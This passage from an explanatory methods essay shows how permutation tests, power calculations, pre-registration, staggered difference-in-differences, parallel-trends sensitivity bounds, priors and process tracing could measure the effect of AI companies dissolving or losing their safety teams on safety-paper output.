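The bootstrap can work with more treated companies, but *Randomization Inference* (2024) notes that it seems to require the companies to be quite similar when there are few in total.

### The smallest possible p-value

A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as extreme as the real one if the event had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant if the p-value is 0.05 or less. A permutation test calculates it by pretending that the event happened to each comparison company in turn, like the placebo tests in the study of mathematics preprints. If the real company shows the largest effect of all, then

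p = 1 ÷ (number of comparison companies + 1)

and the test can't give a smaller value. With five comparison companies, the minimum is 1/6, or about 0.17, so even a team whose output fell to zero wouldn't give a significant result. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 comparison companies. Alvarez and colleagues ask for 20 because they want a value below 0.05. There may not be 19 companies in the world that do comparable alignment research.

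Some investigators leave the real company out when they calculate the p-value. MacKinnon and Webb point out that this can make a big difference when there are few comparisons. With five comparison companies, the smallest possible p-value becomes 0 instead of 0.17. Zero can't be right, because one of the six companies has to rank first even if the event had no effect.

A second event at a different company helps a lot. If two companies out of seven break up their safety teams, the investigator can compare that pair with every other possible pair. There are 21 pairs in all, so the smallest possible p-value with the same five comparison companies is 1/21, or 0.048.

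These calculations assume that the event was equally likely to happen to any of the companies. If OpenAI was five times as likely to break up a team as each of 19 other companies, the smallest p-value would be 5/24, or 0.21. Lei and Sudijono (2024), in *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests*, checked this assumption for California's tobacco programme. With 39 states, the ordinary test gives 1/39, or 0.026. Their refinement, which leaves out two states at a time to get finer p-values, gives 0.024. That result might stop being significant if some states' chances of adopting the programme differed from the average by a factor of more than about 1.4. OpenAI's chance of breaking up a team probably differs from the average by more than that, given how often it has reorganised its safety teams.

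An investigator with few comparison companies could also compare the treated company with its own past. Alvarez and colleagues describe tests of whether the gap between a company and its estimated counterfactual is larger after the event than in earlier periods. With nineteen earlier quarters and one later quarter, the p-value could again be as low as 0.05. These tests don't require the companies to be equally noisy, but they assume that the treated company's own noise hasn't changed, which is hard to believe of an AI company over five years.

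### When ten papers become five

Suppose a team publishes 10 papers in the year before it loses its leader and 5 in the year after. If the loss had no effect, each of the 15 papers was equally likely to appear in either year. The chance of 5 or fewer appearing in the second year is 4,944 ÷ 32,768, or about 0.15. Counting equally lopsided results in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.30. The 95% confidence interval for the change in output runs from a fall of 87% to a rise of 61%.

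Even this is too optimistic if papers arrive in clusters. If each project produces five papers, the team went from two projects to one, and the p-value is 1.

If losing the leader halves the team's expected output from 10 papers to 5, this test has only about an 18% chance of detecting the drop. A study that finds no effect is therefore nearly uninformative. If a halving and no change seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance of a halving is still about 46% after such a result.

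Detecting smaller losses takes far more papers. The approximate figures below hold if papers arrive independently, the investigator counts them over equally long periods before and after the event, and nothing else changes.

| True fall in output | Papers needed before the event for an 80% chance of detecting the fall |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 46 |
| 20% | about 350 |
| 8%, as after the deaths of star scientists | about 2,350 |

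Delaney and colleagues counted about ten safety papers per company per year. At that rate, detecting a 20% fall at one company would take records from 35 years before the event and 35 years after it.

Small studies that find an effect usually overestimate it. If a team published 10 papers before an event, a fall is statistically significant only if it publishes two or fewer afterwards, an apparent loss of at least 80%. If the true loss is 20%, every significant fall will look at least four times its true size. Journals and journalists are more likely to report significant results than null ones, so most published estimates could be exaggerated even if every investigator was honest.

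### Choosing the analysis after seeing the data

An investigator with four dissolved teams, three possible time windows and five outcomes can run 60 analyses. If none of the dissolutions had any effect and the analyses were independent, the chance of finding at least one result significant at the 5% level would be 95%. Real analyses overlap, which lowers that figure, but even five independent outcomes for one event would give a 23% chance. This can happen without dishonesty, because a time window that gives a clear answer is easy to justify afterwards. Some tests also allow deliberate cheating. Lei and Sudijono describe one that adds a random number to get finer p-values, so a researcher could keep drawing new numbers until the result became significant.

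The remedy is to register the analysis by publishing a dated plan before the next event. Companies reorganise their safety teams often enough to make this worthwhile. The plan should define dissolution precisely enough to decide whether a case such as OpenAI's Preparedness team, which the company denies disbanding, counts. It should also name one main outcome, the comparison companies, the test and the length of the study. Since the losses after scientists' deaths took three or four years to become clear, the study should probably last at least four years.

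The investigator should also promise to include every event that meets the definition and to publish the result whatever it is. Otherwise, the dull cases will go unreported. Registering a plan for a past event is still worthwhile if the important data, such as internal staff records, remain closed, though anyone who has followed the news will already have some idea of what those records contain.

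### Combining events with different dates

Pooling several events is the obvious way to get more evidence, but the usual regression can give a badly wrong answer when the events have different dates. In this invented example, A and B lose their safety teams at different times and C keeps its team. The damage grows each year, from 1 paper to 3 and then 6:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
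| A (loses its team at the end of 2023) | 20 | 19 | 17 | 14 |
| B (loses its team at the end of 2025) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| C (keeps its team) | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Between 2025 and 2026, B lost 1 paper, but A lost 3 because its earlier damage was still growing. Using A as the comparison for B gives −1 − (−3) = +2, so losing its team appears to have helped B. The usual regression makes some comparisons of this kind, so it may fail to give a sensible average of the true effects even if trends would have been parallel, as Rambachan and Roth (2022) explain in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*.

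Newer methods compare each company only with companies that haven't yet had an event, then average the results using weights the investigator can see. In the example, comparing B with C gives the correct loss of 1 paper. These methods can still produce too many false alarms when there are few events. Alvarez and Ferman's *Extensions for Inference in Difference-in-Differences with Few Treated Clusters* (2023) adapts Conley and Taber's method and the correction for size to events with different dates.

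With six events at separate companies, an investigator could use a test that relies less on the comparison companies' noise. The test tries all 64 combinations of positive and negative signs on the six estimated effects. If all six effects are losses, only the actual combination and the one with every sign reversed are as extreme, so p is 2/64, or about 0.03. With five events, all losses, p would be about 0.06. The test assumes that noise is equally likely to push an estimate up or down, and that the events have the same effect on average. The second assumption is doubtful if one event closed a large research programme and another closed a team of seven.

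### How wrong can parallel trends be?

These tests all deal with noise, but a study can also fail because the two groups' trends would have diverged even without the event. Rambachan and Roth assume that the resulting error is at most M times the largest gap between the trends before the event. In the invented example at the start, colleagues of a departed researcher seemed to lose 1.0 paper a year, and the largest earlier gap between their trend and the comparison group's was 0.2. Setting M at 1 gives a loss of between 0.8 and 1.2 papers a year, and the loss could be zero only if M were 5 or more. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) generalises the method to allow the average earlier gap in place of the largest, so that one unusual year doesn't determine the answer.

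Rambachan and Roth also suggest a rule for trends that change smoothly. In the same example, the colleagues seemed to lose 1.0 paper a year. Suppose they had already been falling behind by 0.3 papers every year before the departure. If that trend had continued, the departure would explain only 0.7 of the 1.0 paper lost in the first year. If the rate of decline could change by up to 0.1 each year, the first-year loss due to the departure would be between 0.6 and 0.8. The uncertainty grows from 0.1 papers either way in the first year to 0.3 in the second, 0.6 in the third and 1.0 in the fourth, so the range could easily include zero by the time a slow effect became visible.

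Insiders may also have reacted before the event. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* allows for both early reactions and trends that were not parallel. If there was a clear gap between announcement and event, the paper's method uses that period to estimate how much anticipation is plausible. Google's decision to move its safety team out of DeepMind might provide such a gap, if the investigator could find out when staff first heard about the move.

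### Stating a prior

Bounds show the worst case, but some errors are more likely than others. Kwon and Roth (2024), in *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends*, ask the investigator to state a prior, which describes how likely different errors seemed before seeing the data. The estimate is then

effect = measured change − expected error in parallel trends, given the earlier trends

For the colleagues who had been falling behind by 0.3 papers a year, an investigator who expects the decline to continue in full estimates a loss of 0.7 papers, one who expects half of it to continue estimates 0.85, and one who thinks it was about to stop estimates 1.0. More data would measure the earlier decline more precisely, but it couldn't show which investigator was right about what would have happened next. Kwon and Roth stress that the prior matters however precise the data are.

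An investigator can sometimes base the prior on other evidence. In their study of a tax cut for French restaurants, Kwon and Roth based it on earlier research into how industries' profits fluctuate. The resulting ranges were wider than the original study's but still excluded zero in three of the four periods after the cut. For alignment, the prior could come from how much similar topics drifted apart in years without any event. An investigator could also estimate it from the treated company's own earlier trend, but Kwon and Roth urge caution about doing this even with nine earlier periods, which is more than most alignment teams have.

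Rambachan and Roth's confidence ranges and Kwon and Roth's estimates don't solve the problem of having only one event. Both need a reliable margin of error for each year, and the usual formulas can't produce one for a single treated company.

Priors about the effect itself matter even more when there are few papers. The team that went from 10 papers to 5 is an example. A sceptic expects a fall of about 10% and is 95% sure that the true change lies between a fall of 26% and a rise of 10%. After seeing the data, the sceptic estimates a fall of about 12%. Someone who also expects a fall of 10%, but thinks anything from a fall of 66% to a rise of 140% is plausible, ends up estimating a fall of about 31%. Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the priors rather than the 15 papers, so each person should publish their prior beside the result.

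### When documents tell more than a regression

With so few events, an investigator may learn more by working out exactly what happened in one of them. Political scientists call this process tracing. The investigator uses emails, meeting notes, drafts and interviews to follow a decision step by step, asking at each step what the records should contain if a given explanation is true.

A single document can be far more informative than a null result from a count of papers. Suppose an investigator thinks there is an even chance that a safety team's tests delayed a model's release, then finds a memo in which executives postpone the release and cite those tests. If such a memo would exist 60% of the time when the tests caused the delay and 5% of the time when they didn't, the chance that they caused it rises from 50% to 92%. These numbers are invented. A company might also write such a memo to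 make an unrelated delay look responsible, and that possibility makes the memo weaker evidence.

Documents are most useful when a few people made a specific decision and left dated records of it, as when a company releases a model or allocates computing power. They can also separate causes that a regression or a comparison with other companies can't. Suppose OpenAI published 10 fewer safety papers than expected after July 2026. Its records might show that managers cancelled four of the missing projects when they divided the Preparedness team, and that researchers left three others to deal with the Hugging Face hack.

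A regression is better at finding effects that nobody noticed or decided on. No memo would record that a departed researcher's former coauthors had slowly run out of ideas. People also misremember, and they have reasons to exaggerate or deny a team's influence, as the conflicting accounts of OpenAI's dismissals in October 2026 suggest. Companies can also choose which of their internal records to release.

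Even if a team caused a decision, the decision may not have depended on the team, since someone else might have raised the same warning a week later. The investigator should check whether another group was already running similar tests, and whether executives ignored a similar warning from someone else.

The investigator can use each method to check the other. If documents suggest that a departure mainly hurt junior staff who worked on one topic, the investigator can register that prediction and see whether their output fell relative to similar staff at other companies. If the documents explain seven missing papers and the regression estimates a loss of ten, the other three may be noise, or the investigator may have missed something in the records. If rival companies cancelled the same kinds of project in the same month, the investigator should doubt that the reorganisation was the real reason,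 even if OpenAI's memo cites it.
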